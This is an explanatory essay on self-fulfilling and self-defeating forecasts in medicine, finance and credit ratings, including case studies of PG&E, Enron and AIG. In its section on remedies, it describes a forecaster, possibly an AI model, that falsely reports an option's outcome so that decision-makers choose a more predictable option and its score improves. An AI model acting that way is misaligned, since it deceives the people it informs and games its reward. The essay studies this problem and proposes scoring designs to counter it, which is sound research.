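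In medicine, a harmful prediction model can appear to improve after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

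The town's figures show what happens to the usual test. Suppose that under the old policy 62 percent of 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours died within six months, and 38 percent of 1,000 patients with slow-growing ones. Under the new policy, the first group gets no radiotherapy and 80 percent die, which is 180 more deaths than before. The second group still gets radiotherapy, which does nothing for it, and 38 percent die as before.

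Medical researchers commonly judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who die from those who survive. The standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5. Here the AUC rises from 0.62 to 0.72 because the deaths of the untreated patients widened the gap between the groups.

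A calibration check, which tests whether 62 percent of the patients given a 62 percent risk actually die, would at first expose the problem, since 80 percent of them died. But staff who see a calibration error usually suspect that their data are out of date. If they retrain the model, it will correctly predict 80 percent, and the patients will look more hopeless than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for choosing treatments, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference.

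For the same reason, a falling AUC can be a good sign. Suppose a hospital that had been treating nobody uses the model to find high-risk patients and treats them, and their death rate drops from 62 to 45 percent, saving 170 lives. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54, so if the hospital monitored only discrimination, it might scrap the model.

These proofs cover a simple setting, with two kinds of patient, a centre that used to treat everyone or no one, and a fixed cutoff. Harmful cases also appeared in simulations with moderate treatment effects, but the simulations used no patient data, so they do not show how common the harm is. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer, partly to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients who seem unlikely to benefit. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds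 oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors use a model to exclude patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival, and the technique later improves, nobody will learn that those patients could now be saved.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that this loss of knowledge occurs even when the prediction does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who was predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was correct, but the patient's death is not evidence of that.

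Sharing a model makes the mistake harder to find. If some hospitals kept treating fast-growing tumours, their records would show the benefit that the others had given up, but no such records accumulate if every hospital follows the same model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier AI predictions influenced, and searching large data sets for patients whom doctors treated without an AI prediction or in spite of one. That works only while enough doctors still treat patients this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups of caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers lack it.

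### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Whether a prediction confirms or undermines itself depends on how people respond to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will die, and doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment. The other predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, and staff respond with follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

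Sometimes any forecast will be wrong. Suppose the banks go back to giving everyone the same terms, and the town council starts giving grants to any group whose predicted failure rate is above 50 percent. A grant cuts the failure rate of irregular businesses from 62 to 40 percent. If the model predicts more than 50 percent, 40 percent will fail, and if it predicts 50 or less, 62 percent will. With repeated retraining, its prediction alternates between 62 and 40 percent forever, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a problem with no stable model.

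Crowds can make a forecast wrong even without a council. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that recommends a small road to drivers leaving a concert because it is the fastest. So many take it that it becomes the slow one. Each extra driver makes the road less attractive, whereas each depositor who leaves a bank gives the others more reason to leave. An AI judgment shared by thousands of people would therefore tend to defeat itself in the case of the road and fulfil itself in the case of the bank.

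An election forecast can make the result it predicts more likely or less likely. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, proposes conditions under which prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability, influence what they forecast. A self-fulfilling effect is most likely when the price move is credible and lasts, the people responding are mainly donors, party officials and journalists, no strong rival signal such as a poll points elsewhere, and the market is the one the press usually cites. For example, a donor who reads that a candidate is going to lose may stop giving, which makes the loss more likely. The effect is most likely to reverse when victory seems so certain that the favourite's supporters stay at home, or when the other side's supporters are alarmed and turn out.

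Nechepurenko measures the credibility of a price move with an index that multiplies how far the move persists, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the trading is spread among traders. After the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the price of a Trump victory on the site Polymarket jumped 11 points, but four hours later it was up only two. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, the price rose almost as much and stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the shooting. Both values rest partly on rough judgments about who was trading, and Nechepurenko did not test whether the move with the higher value changed behaviour more.

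The index also cannot predict the direction of the effect. On the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain about a 75 percent chance, and forecasts that October gave Hillary Clinton 84 to 90 percent, but both lost. Complacency may have contributed to these misses, but so may ordinary forecasting error, and Nechepurenko accepts that nobody can separate the two without knowing how people would have voted if they had seen no forecast.

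### Remedies aimed at the forecaster

One way to avoid these circles is to forecast the outcome of each possible response separately. For the town with the grants, a correct forecast is that 62 percent of irregular businesses will fail without a grant and 40 percent with one. Both figures remain true whatever the council decides. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. If suppliers also read the forecast and stop giving the businesses credit, the figures can be wrong again.

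Conditional forecasts are more useful to a council making one decision than to a bank's thousands of depositors, who each decide separately. A forecast that the bank will fail if it loses 40 percent of its deposits, and survive otherwise, may be perfectly reliable. But each depositor needs to know whether the others are about to withdraw their money, and the forecast does not predict that.

They also create an opportunity for manipulation. Researchers normally reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the best expected score. The average squared error in the town is one such rule, where lower is better. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats a standard example of how such a rule can fail, which also fits the town. Suppose the council must choose between tax relief, under which half of the irregular businesses would survive, and free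 advice, under which a quarter would. An honest forecaster leads the council to choose tax relief and has an expected squared error of 0.25, because each business is equally likely to survive or fail. A forecaster who falsely claims that tax relief would save only 20 percent, but gives the correct figure for advice, leads the council to choose advice and has an expected error of about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the council never tries tax relief.

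Ordinary training does not reward this kind of steering, since the outcomes in the training data have already happened. Hudson notes that it might still arise if a model searches possible answers for the one likely to score best, or if competition selects for models whose predictions came true, for whatever reason.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how far scoring can go wrong and whether a better formula would help. Its example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each turn out to be accurate. Under squared error, 10 and 90 score equally well, but the best score goes to a forecast of 100 percent, which would make the real chance of a run about 95 percent.

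For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that scoring rules can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to an accurate one as desired. Such rules penalize error heavily compared with how much they reward predictable outcomes. They work only if there is a limit on how sharply outcomes respond to the forecast, and a loan clause that lets lenders demand immediate repayment may violate this condition. For questions with more than two answers, such as whether a borrower will repay, renegotiate or default, they prove that no rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where audits are possible.

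Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. The decision-maker can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster never gains by recommending a worse decision, so the decision-maker needs to state exactly what a good result is worth and know roughly how much better the best option is than the next. Alternatively, the decision-maker can base the payment on the estimated gap between the forecast and how often the event happens once the forecast is made. In the town, this would favour the stable model, which has no gap, over the optimal one, which has a gap of six points. But estimating a frequency requires several outcomes under the same conditions, and a bank provides only one.

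Even an honest forecaster would not solve the newspaper's problem, because it would have no more reason to choose 10 percent over 90 than Manso's agency has to choose the soft equilibrium.

Hudson's own remedy is to make forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so a forecaster can gain only at its rivals' expense. It then gains nothing by steering the council towards a more predictable choice, because that makes its rivals' forecasts easier too. The council also agrees to believe the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely claims that tax relief would save 20 percent of businesses, a rival can report the true 50 percent, the council will choose tax relief, and the rival will outscore the liar. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the council makes its best choice, and in a small simulated environment this kind of scoring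 removed manipulation that models had already learned.

The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true odds, which is a serious limitation for shared assessments. If two similar models both wrongly estimate that tax relief would save 20 percent, neither gains an advantage over the other, the council chooses advice, and the error goes uncorrected. The mechanism also uses conditional forecasts, so it has their limits. A council may find it hard to ignore the gloomier of two conflicting forecasts. If it averages them instead, the result holds for two forecasters but can fail for three or more, because one forecaster may not be able to outweigh the others' false pessimism.

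### Adoption, similarity and feedback

The town has one model that every bank uses. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, consider a financial market in which only some investors use AI and their models are only partly alike. They combine four quantities into a measure of how strongly AI errors reinforce themselves:

r = (adoption × similarity × feedback strength) ÷ price impact.

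Adoption is the share of institutions that trade on AI signals, and similarity is how closely those signals agree. Feedback strength is how much a mistaken price changes the asset's real value, for instance by making it harder for a company to borrow. Price impact is how much an order of a given size moves the price. An error's total effect is its initial effect multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − r).

The same arithmetic applies to the town. Its model first predicts a risk 12 points above 50, the banks' response adds three points, the response to those adds three-quarters of a point, and so on until the excess reaches 12 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 16 points. Since r is the product of adoption, similarity and feedback strength, the self-reinforcement disappears if any of them is zero. Similar models without feedback still make prices more volatile, but their errors are not self-fulfilling. Halving the similarity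 of the models halves r if the other quantities stay the same. If r starts at 0.35, that cuts the amplification from 54 percent to 21 percent.

Meng and Chen prove these properties, without data, for a simplified market in which traders and market makers follow linear rules. They also prove that r grows faster than adoption does, and that adoption can jump when fund managers become too afraid of being wrong alone. In the model, if people lose skill while relying on AI, removing the pressure that caused the jump isn't enough to reverse it.

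The faster-than-proportional growth in r depends on a questionable step. In the model, market makers can anticipate similar AI trades more easily, so price impact falls as adoption rises, which increases r. Meng and Chen describe this as the market becoming thinner. But low price impact normally means a deep market that can absorb large orders, and they define their symbol for price impact as the inverse of market depth. It is hard to see why errors that spread through prices should spread most where trades move prices least. With constant price impact, r would rise only in proportion to adoption, though the amplification would still accelerate.

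Meng and Chen calibrate their model with adoption at 0.70, similarity at 0.60 and feedback strength at 0.28, and calculate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. They infer adoption from the growing resemblance between institutions' holdings, so that resemblance cannot also be independent evidence that adoption causes it. They infer similarity from the finding that returns vary less among institutions that use AI than among those that do not, and feedback strength from how slowly prices return to estimated values. They call feedback strength their least directly identified parameter, because investors who are learning gradually would produce the same pattern.

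Average similarity between portfolios, measured from the quarterly reports that large American investment managers file with the SEC, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. But the figures for price crashes within a single day come from the model, since Meng and Chen had no intraday trading records. Their simulation results also depend on the calibrated values. When they cut similarity from 0.7 to 0.3 and adjusted adoption to match, the amplification fell from 52 percent to 8 percent. In another simulation that started with a tenth of institutions using AI, adoption levelled off at about 40 percent, below the 70 percent used in their main estimate.

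## Case reports: rating triggers at Pacific Gas and Electric, Enron and AIG

In December 2001, when Enron went bankrupt, Moody's asked almost 1,900 American companies outside the financial industry to list every contract that a change in their credit rating could affect. Of the 771 companies rated Ba1 or higher that replied, 675 had rating triggers, Moody's (2002) reported the following July. They listed 2,819 triggers with 3,681 possible effects, because one trigger can have several effects as a rating falls. In a swap, where two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate, one downgrade might raise the company's costs, the next might require it to hand over collateral (cash or other assets that the other party can keep if the company fails to pay), and a further one might end the contract.

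The totals are rough. One retailer had 402 of the triggers, all of which would require it to buy outside insurance for its shops and distribution centres. Other companies wrote only "multiple occurrences" or left out their commercial contracts, so Moody's thought the true number was higher.

The table lists the main effects, roughly from mildest to most dangerous, with the share of each that companies had disclosed in their SEC filings.

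| Effect | What happens after the downgrade | Share of all effects | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company must tell its lenders | 1% | 26% |
| Pricing grid | The company pays more interest | 21% | 42% |
| Collateral | The company must hand over cash or other security | 22% | 6% |
| Termination | The other party can end a swap and collect what the company owes on it | 9% | 5% |
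| Early amortisation | Financiers stop buying the company's unpaid customer bills | 3% | 14% |
| Default | The company loses a credit line, and the lender may demand its money | 5% | 20% |
| Acceleration | The company must repay a bank loan early | 4% | 20% |
| Put | Bondholders can make the company buy back its bonds | 3% | 45% |

Moody's considered pricing grids, the kind of clause in Manso's model and in Disney's credit line, relatively harmless. It worried about clauses that cut off credit or make debt due, because they take cash from a company when it has trouble raising any. Defaults, accelerations and puts made up about one in eight of the triggers' effects.

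Companies had disclosed 22.5 percent of their triggers. Leaving out pricing grids, they had disclosed about one effect in six, so an investor who read a company's filings would usually not find the clauses that mattered most. Some companies did not know about their own triggers until they searched their files to answer Moody's. Firms that license software built on a shared AI score could also be unaware of the automatic actions that depend on the score if nobody keeps a list of them.

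Some of the clauses were in places where few lenders would look. Small airlines had agreements that let credit card companies hold back more of the ticket money as the airline's rating fell. Mining companies in Ontario could use their own financial strength to guarantee the cost of closing a mine, but had to provide security if they lost their investment-grade rating. At one company, executives' deferred pay would become payable in a lump sum if both Moody's and S&P rated the company junk.

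Clauses could also conflict. Northern Border Partners, a pipeline company, had sold $475 million of notes that it would have to offer to buy back if either agency cut it below investment grade. Making that offer would have put it in default on its bank loans, so such a downgrade would have forced it to break its agreement with either the noteholders or the banks. It could avoid this only by renegotiating or replacing the bank loans, which it considered too costly.

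A trigger can lead to another downgrade even if no lender leaves. A springing lien gives one lender a claim on particular assets, such as the company's inventory, once the rating falls to a stated level. The other lenders then have fewer assets to claim if the company fails. The agency therefore has good reason to cut the rating of their debt again, perhaps by several grades, and it can be right at every step of such a downgrade spiral.

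### Pacific Gas and Electric

The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was losing money before any rating trigger took effect. In 2000, wholesale electricity prices in the state soared while regulators held down what the company could charge its customers, so it sold power for less than it paid. Rating agencies cut its rating to junk in January 2001, and it filed for bankruptcy in April.

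Pamela Stumpp, the Moody's executive who led the trigger survey, explained to CFO magazine how the downgrade had affected PG&E. The company financed itself partly with commercial paper, which is debt that companies repay within months, usually by selling more of it. Its banks had agreed to fund the paper, but the downgrade let them stop. PG&E then failed to repay paper that came due, which put it in default on its floating-rate notes, senior notes, medium-term notes and pollution-control bonds. The California Power Exchange, where the utility bought electricity, also demanded collateral for every trade. PG&E therefore needed more cash to buy power while it was losing its ability to borrow.

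The clause was meant to protect the banks, but it left the holders of the commercial paper as unsecured creditors, with no claim on any particular asset. Stumpp said such triggers led to "mutual assured destruction" for borrower and creditor. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Credit Cliff Dynamic When Rating Agencies Pull the Trigger* likewise argues that triggers probably defeated their own purpose, because they caused or hastened bankruptcies that harmed every creditor.

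The article also says that triggers precipitated PG&E's bankruptcy, which is probably right about the timing. But the triggers did not create the gap between what the company paid for power and what it could charge. Southern California Edison, which served much of the south of the state, faced the same gap, and the article lists both utilities among companies that had recently gone over a credit cliff. Edison never filed for bankruptcy, and in October 2001 it reached a settlement with the state regulator that let it recover its costs from customers. The two utilities differed in other ways, and a single comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that PG&E's survival depended more on its electricity rates than on its credit rating. The downgrade hastened the failure and spread it to nearly all of the company's debts at once.

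### Enron

Enron made much of its money by trading gas and electricity, and its trading partners had to believe that it would pay them. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, concluded that the trading business could not operate or grow without an investment-grade rating.

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a loss of about $1 billion on bad investments and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that Enron's chief financial officer had been running partnerships that hid some of the company's losses and debts. The SEC began an inquiry, the chief financial officer resigned, and Enron, struggling to sell its commercial paper, used up its bank credit lines.

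The table sets the price of Enron's shares, as Lieberman and his staff reported it, beside its ratings on the same days.

| Date in 2001 | Share price | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | $20.65 | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ |
| 8 November | $8.41 | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- |
| 28 November | Just over $1 | B2 | B- | CC |

Investors did not need a downgrade to lose confidence in Enron. By 8 November its shares had lost 59 percent of their value, while the agencies had lowered its rating by only one or two grades.

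On 8 November Moody's also read the terms of Enron's proposed merger with Dynegy, a rival energy company. It told Enron that it might cut the rating to junk, because Dynegy and the banks financing the deal could withdraw too easily. Senior bankers then telephoned the head of Moody's, and the parties changed the terms. Diaz, the Moody's director, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the parties removed a material adverse change clause, which typically lets a buyer withdraw if the other company's condition worsens. They also removed rating triggers from the financing agreement and promised up to $1 billion of new equity. He said that these changes, not the calls, had persuaded Moody's. On 9 November Moody's lowered Enron only to Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating.

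All three agencies told the committee's staff that they had kept Enron above junk until 28 November solely because of the merger. For almost three weeks, the merger and the rating depended on each other, because the agencies based the rating on the merger and a junk rating would have exposed Enron to demands for cash that might have driven Dynegy away. The agencies may have hoped for something like Manso's soft equilibrium, in which a high rating is accurate partly because the agency gives it.

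But one trigger took effect while Enron still had an investment-grade rating. S&P had also cut the rating by one step on 9 November, to BBB-, which allowed the trustee of an affiliated partnership to demand $690 million. The agencies learned of the demand only on 19 November, when Enron published its quarterly report. They knew of similar clauses in Enron's other deals but had never asked whether there were more, and Enron officials told S&P that the current management had not known about this one either. On 20 November, S&P said that it believed Enron could cope.

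The $690 million was nearly half of the $1.5 billion in cash that Dynegy provided to Enron under the merger agreement. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, triggers also required Enron to repay, refinance or put up cash against another $3.9 billion of facilities. The two sums together were about three times Dynegy's cash.

Dynegy and Enron renegotiated their merger. On 28 November all three agencies heard that the new terms gave Dynegy more ways to withdraw and that the banks were not adding cash, and they cut Enron to junk. Ronald Barone, the S&P director responsible for the rating, testified that S&P cut it before Dynegy publicly called off the merger. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

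The committee's staff treated those four days as proof that the agencies had noticed the trouble far too late. Someone who blames triggers could equally say that the company went bankrupt so soon because the downgrade made its debts due. Either explanation would account for a bankruptcy within days, so the timing does not show which is correct.

Enron's earlier high rating was the judgment that proved false, because the company had hidden its fraud from the agencies. Barone testified that Enron had disguised almost $4 billion of loans as financial hedges. It had also given the agencies what it called a "kitchen sink analysis" of its obligations, which left out the partnerships that later became notorious. On 8 November it admitted to having overstated its earnings since 1997 by roughly half a billion dollars, about a fifth of the total. If the agencies had known all this, they would have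 given Enron a much worse rating long before.

Biggs's test is to ask what would have happened if only the assessment had been different. If the agencies had kept Enron at investment grade on 28 November, it might have had longer to deal with the $3.9 billion. But it would still have been short of cash, with a merger partner trying to get out of the deal and trading partners who no longer trusted its accounts. A week earlier, Fitch had called Enron's financial condition "untenable" without the merger. The last downgrade therefore mostly reflected a failure already under way. The downgrade of 9 November did more harm in itself, because it cost Enron badly needed cash and exposed another debt that nobody had mentioned.

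S&P gave triggers more of the blame, writing in January 2002 that they had contributed significantly to Enron's default. The agencies were then facing heavy criticism for their own ratings of Enron, so they had a reason to emphasise the role of clauses written by others.

### Whether to downgrade a company for its triggers

In the survival tests that Manso criticised, Moody's did not let a company count on credit lines that a trigger could cut off. It also stated that it would not withhold a downgrade to avoid the harm a trigger might do. This rule is defensible. If agencies withheld downgrades for this reason, the companies closest to collapse would get the most lenient treatment, and a company could protect its rating by agreeing to more dangerous triggers.

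Solomon Samson of S&P explained to CFO magazine the problem with counting rating triggers against a company. A company that has long been rated BBB-, the lowest investment grade, might take out a loan that falls due if it is downgraded to junk. The loan makes the company riskier, so the agency might want to lower the rating by one step, but doing so would make the loan fall due. "Then we're not providing information about the risk, we're just blowing it away," said Samson, who called this a paradox. S&P had pointed out the same circularity days after Enron's bankruptcy.

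Moody's avoided part of the problem by keeping its warnings about triggers separate from its ratings. It did not expect to downgrade any company solely because of the triggers that company had disclosed to it. It planned to mention triggers in its research on each company, though it had promised to keep the details of those not publicly disclosed confidential. A written warning can tell investors about a trigger without setting it off, and although it can still frighten them, they then decide for themselves how to respond. Samson thought companies might start removing triggers, and a few, including El Paso and Williams, had already begun to do so.

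### AIG

In August 2008 the insurer AIG published an estimate of what its rating triggers would cost, and a month later they took effect. AIG had about $1 trillion in assets. One of its subsidiaries, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond defaults. By the end of 2007 the subsidiary had sold swaps covering $78 billion of complicated securities, many of them built from mortgages. Under many of the contracts, AIG had to give the buyer collateral if the market price of the covered security fell, even without a default.

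The amount of collateral AIG had to post depended partly on its own credit rating. According to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, AIG had $17.1 billion of contracts with the investment bank Goldman Sachs on which it did not have to cover the first 4 percent of any fall in price as long as its rating stayed in the AA category. On $9.9 billion of contracts with Merrill Lynch, the allowance was 8 percent, and it shrank as AIG's rating fell. These allowances were worth up to about $680 million and $790 million. A downgrade that removed them could make both sums due overnight, without any change in the securities that AIG had insured.

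AIG gave the amounts in its quarterly report, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). If Moody's and S&P cut its ratings to A1 and A+, the other parties to its contracts could demand up to $13.3 billion in collateral, and about $1.2 billion more if the ratings fell another step. They could also end some contracts early, which would cost AIG up to $4.6 billion after the first cut and another $0.8 billion after the second. These amounts total $19.9 billion.

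On 15 September Moody's cut AIG from Aa3 to A2, and S&P cut it from AA- to A-, so AIG had passed both steps. According to the *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), which Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), based on internal records and interviews, AIG needed another $20 billion for collateral and terminated contracts because of the downgrades. AIG's estimate was close, although luck must have played a part, because the amounts depended on market prices that had moved since July. The rule channel is at least predictable, because anyone who has all the contracts can add up in advance what a downgrade would cost.

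Nobody could add up the cost of the information channel in the same way. AIG also had a large business lending out securities that belonged to its life insurance companies. Borrowers left cash as a deposit, and by the end of 2007 AIG had invested 65 percent of that cash in mortgage-backed and similar securities, which became hard to sell. Borrowers could usually return a security and ask for their cash with a day's notice, whatever AIG's rating was. McDonald and Paulson write that borrowers seem to have hurried to do so after AIG announced large losses on 6 August, partly because those losses might lead to a downgrade. AIG paid borrowers $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. According to the GAO, more and more firms also refused to trade with AIG after the downgrade because they feared that it would fail.

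AIG had spent the preceding weekend looking for private money. On 11 and 12 September, estimates of how much it needed ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion. By 14 September they ranged from $35 billion to $124 billion. The highest figure was for a case in which all its securities borrowers and certain other creditors wanted their money back in the same week. AIG was already expecting the downgrade, so these estimates may include the cost of the downgrade.

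One group of investors offered a $30 billion package on condition that the agencies commit to keeping AIG at AA-. The rescue and the rating therefore depended on each other, as they had with Enron's merger. AIG's board rejected the offer as too small and too conditional. On 15 September, the day of the downgrade, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and banks failed to arrange a $75 billion loan for AIG. On 16 September the Federal Reserve Board authorised an emergency loan of up to $85 billion, on terms that gave the government 79.9 percent of the company.

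AIG's debt then grew as it used the rescue loan, and by November there were fears that the agencies would downgrade it again. The Treasury bought $40 billion of new AIG shares so that the company could repay part of the loan. Federal Reserve officials told the GAO that the ratings had been a critical consideration throughout, because another downgrade would have created large new demands for cash and might have put the government's money at risk. The spiral stopped because AIG, unlike ordinary borrowers, had the backing of a government willing to keep putting in money until the agencies were satisfied.

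The downgrade did not cause AIG's losses. McDonald and Paulson put the losses on credit default swaps and securities lending at about $50 billion by 16 September, roughly half the capital AIG had at the start of the year. The downgrade therefore looks like a late but accurate report of a company in deep trouble.

However, most of that $50 billion was a fall in market prices, and prices in September 2008 may have been too low. Losses on the swaps that covered the complicated mortgage securities exceeded 40 percent of the amount AIG had insured. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up two companies to buy these securities and those from the lending business, and by September 2014 the securities had lost almost 4 percent of their principal. McDonald and Paulson expect that figure to rise, and they conclude that AIG was wrong to believe the securities would pay in full. But they add that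 one generally can't tell, even in hindsight, how much of a price change came from real losses and how much from a lack of buyers, and that government intervention affected the result.

Accounts of AIG's life insurance companies also differ. McDonald and Paulson calculate that several of the largest would have appeared insolvent without the money AIG put into them after the rescue. New York's insurance superintendent at the time, Eric Dinallo, told Congress that the life insurers would have been solvent by about $10 billion without it.

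The downgrade hastened AIG's crisis by making about $20 billion due at once. If prices were going to recover, AIG mainly needed time, and the downgrade took that time away. If the losses were permanent, AIG would have failed later anyway. The securities borrowers were also already leaving, and Lehman's collapse made it harder to find a lender that day. A different rating is more likely to have saved AIG than PG&E or Enron, but the evidence does not show that it would have.

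### The companies that did not fail

Case reports trace the causes of past failures, so they can show how a trigger works but not how often triggers do harm. Seven out of eight companies in the Moody's survey had triggers, so even if triggers had no effect, about seven out of eight failures among similar companies would involve a company that had them.

Companies that survive their triggers get much less attention. In June 2001 S&P cut the telecommunications company Lucent to junk, which raised the interest on a $6.5 billion credit facility, but Lucent did not go bankrupt. Chicago's banks later chose not to use their clauses, and some companies may have persuaded their banks to waive one and had no reason to announce it. A company can also fail after getting rid of a trigger. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, went bankrupt in July 2002 amid an accounting scandal. It had once had a $2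 billion financing programme that would have stopped buying its customers' unpaid bills if WorldCom lost its investment-grade rating, but that trigger was gone by the time of the bankruptcy.

The missing cases could also make triggers look less harmful than they are. Companies had disclosed fewer than a quarter of their triggers, and few of the most common serious ones, so a trigger may have caused the final collapse of companies whose failures were blamed on bad management or falling sales. Enron revealed the $690 million demand in its own quarterly report, less than two weeks before its bankruptcy.

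Comparing the default rates of companies with and without triggers would not show whether triggers cause defaults either. Moody's found that triggers were most common in contracts with companies near the investment-grade boundary, because lenders want protection from the borrowers they trust least. Those companies would default more often than others even without triggers. A fair test needs borrowers whose ratings changed for reasons unrelated to their finances.

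## Natural experiments: what a rating does when the borrower has not changed

When a company's bonds lose value after a downgrade, investors may be reacting to the rating or to the trouble that prompted it. Bayona and colleagues point out that studies of ratings often have this problem, because the agency and the investors may be looking at the same facts.

Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which something other than the borrower's finances changes a rating or its consequences. For example, an agency may revise its scale and give new grades to borrowers whose finances have not changed, or a regulator may give legal force to ratings that investors could already see. Researchers then compare the affected bonds with similar unaffected ones over the same period, and treat the difference in how the two groups changed as the effect. This works only if the two groups would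 otherwise have changed in the same way.

Most of these studies measure yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. It also indicates what the borrower would have to pay on new debt.

### New grades for unchanged borrowers

When John Moody published his first ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, no law or contract yet referred to them. *The Value of Ratings* finds that public information explained most of his grades. Even so, yields rose on bonds that he graded lower than their prices implied. Dealers also narrowed the gap between their buying and selling prices for the bonds he rated, which suggests that the ratings made investors more willing to trade. Moody may still have noticed something that investors had missed, in which case prices were adjusting to the facts.

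Moody's changed its scale for the first time on 26 April 1982, when it split most of its grades into numbered steps. A bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3, so its holders learned whether Moody's thought it was one of the stronger or weaker A bonds. Moody's gave no warning and regraded every bond at once, so no company's news could explain the timing. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, found a statistically significant change in yields on the bonds that Moody's marked down.

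Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, also looked at the same companies' shares. When a rating was better than expected, the company's debt gained value and its shares lost value, leaving the total unchanged. The likely reason is that investors learned the company was less risky than they had thought. In an indebted company, lower risk helps lenders, who bear much of the loss from a bad outcome, and hurts owners, who keep the gains from a good one.

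Kliger and Sarig's finding is evidence against a self-fulfilling effect. In Manso's model, a better rating makes bankruptcy less likely and so raises the value of the whole company, but they found no such rise. However, 1982 was a weak test of his model, because loan contracts signed before that April could not refer to rating steps that did not yet exist. An issuer whose bond went from A to A3 therefore paid nothing extra under the contracts it already had.

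The largest test came in April and May 2010, when Moody's moved its ratings of American state and local governments to the global scale it used for companies and countries. Moody's had long rated these governments on a separate scale, which measured how likely they were to need extraordinary help from a higher level of government to avoid default. The global scale measured expected losses instead. The move raised the grades of nearly 18,000 local governments by up to three steps, on bonds worth more than $2.2 trillion, according to *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes*. Moody's stated that the change did not reflect any improvement in credit quality.

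*Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) found that investors accepted lower yields on upgraded bonds even though the borrowers had not changed. Private individuals dominate the municipal bond market, and no regulator sets capital requirements for them or limits what they may hold. Houben (2019), in a digest of the study with the same title, reports that the effect was largest for the biggest upgrades and that ratings were most informative where investors had little other information.

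Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015) found in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing* that Moody's ratings on the upgraded governments' new bonds rose by half a step more than those on other governments' new bonds, and that their yields fell by about 0.10 percentage points more. S&P, which had only one scale, did not change its grades for the same bonds, which supports the assumption that the upgraded governments' finances had not improved. Investors still responded to Moody's new grade, so the second opinion gave limited protection against the influence of the first.

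After the upgrades, the upgraded governments' bond issues grew 11 percent relative to those of other governments. In counties where Moody's had upgraded every local government, the total amount borrowed rose about 22 percent more than in counties where it had upgraded none. Local government employment rose about 6 percent more in the year of the change, and total wages and salaries about 10 percent more. Lower interest cannot explain the extra jobs, because a cut of 0.10 percentage points on an average issue of $4.5 million saves only $4,500 a year. The money must have come mostly from the extra borrowing. In the published version, Adelino and colleagues (2017) estimated that each additional dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90.

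The job estimates are less certain than the yield estimates. The estimate for government jobs is smaller and less precise over the period from 2007 to 2012, partly because the other counties began to catch up. The gain in private employment falls from about 3 percent to about 1 percent when the comparison includes only places that Moody's rated. The upgraded counties may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their recovery from the financial crisis, although employment in the two groups had moved together for the previous two years.

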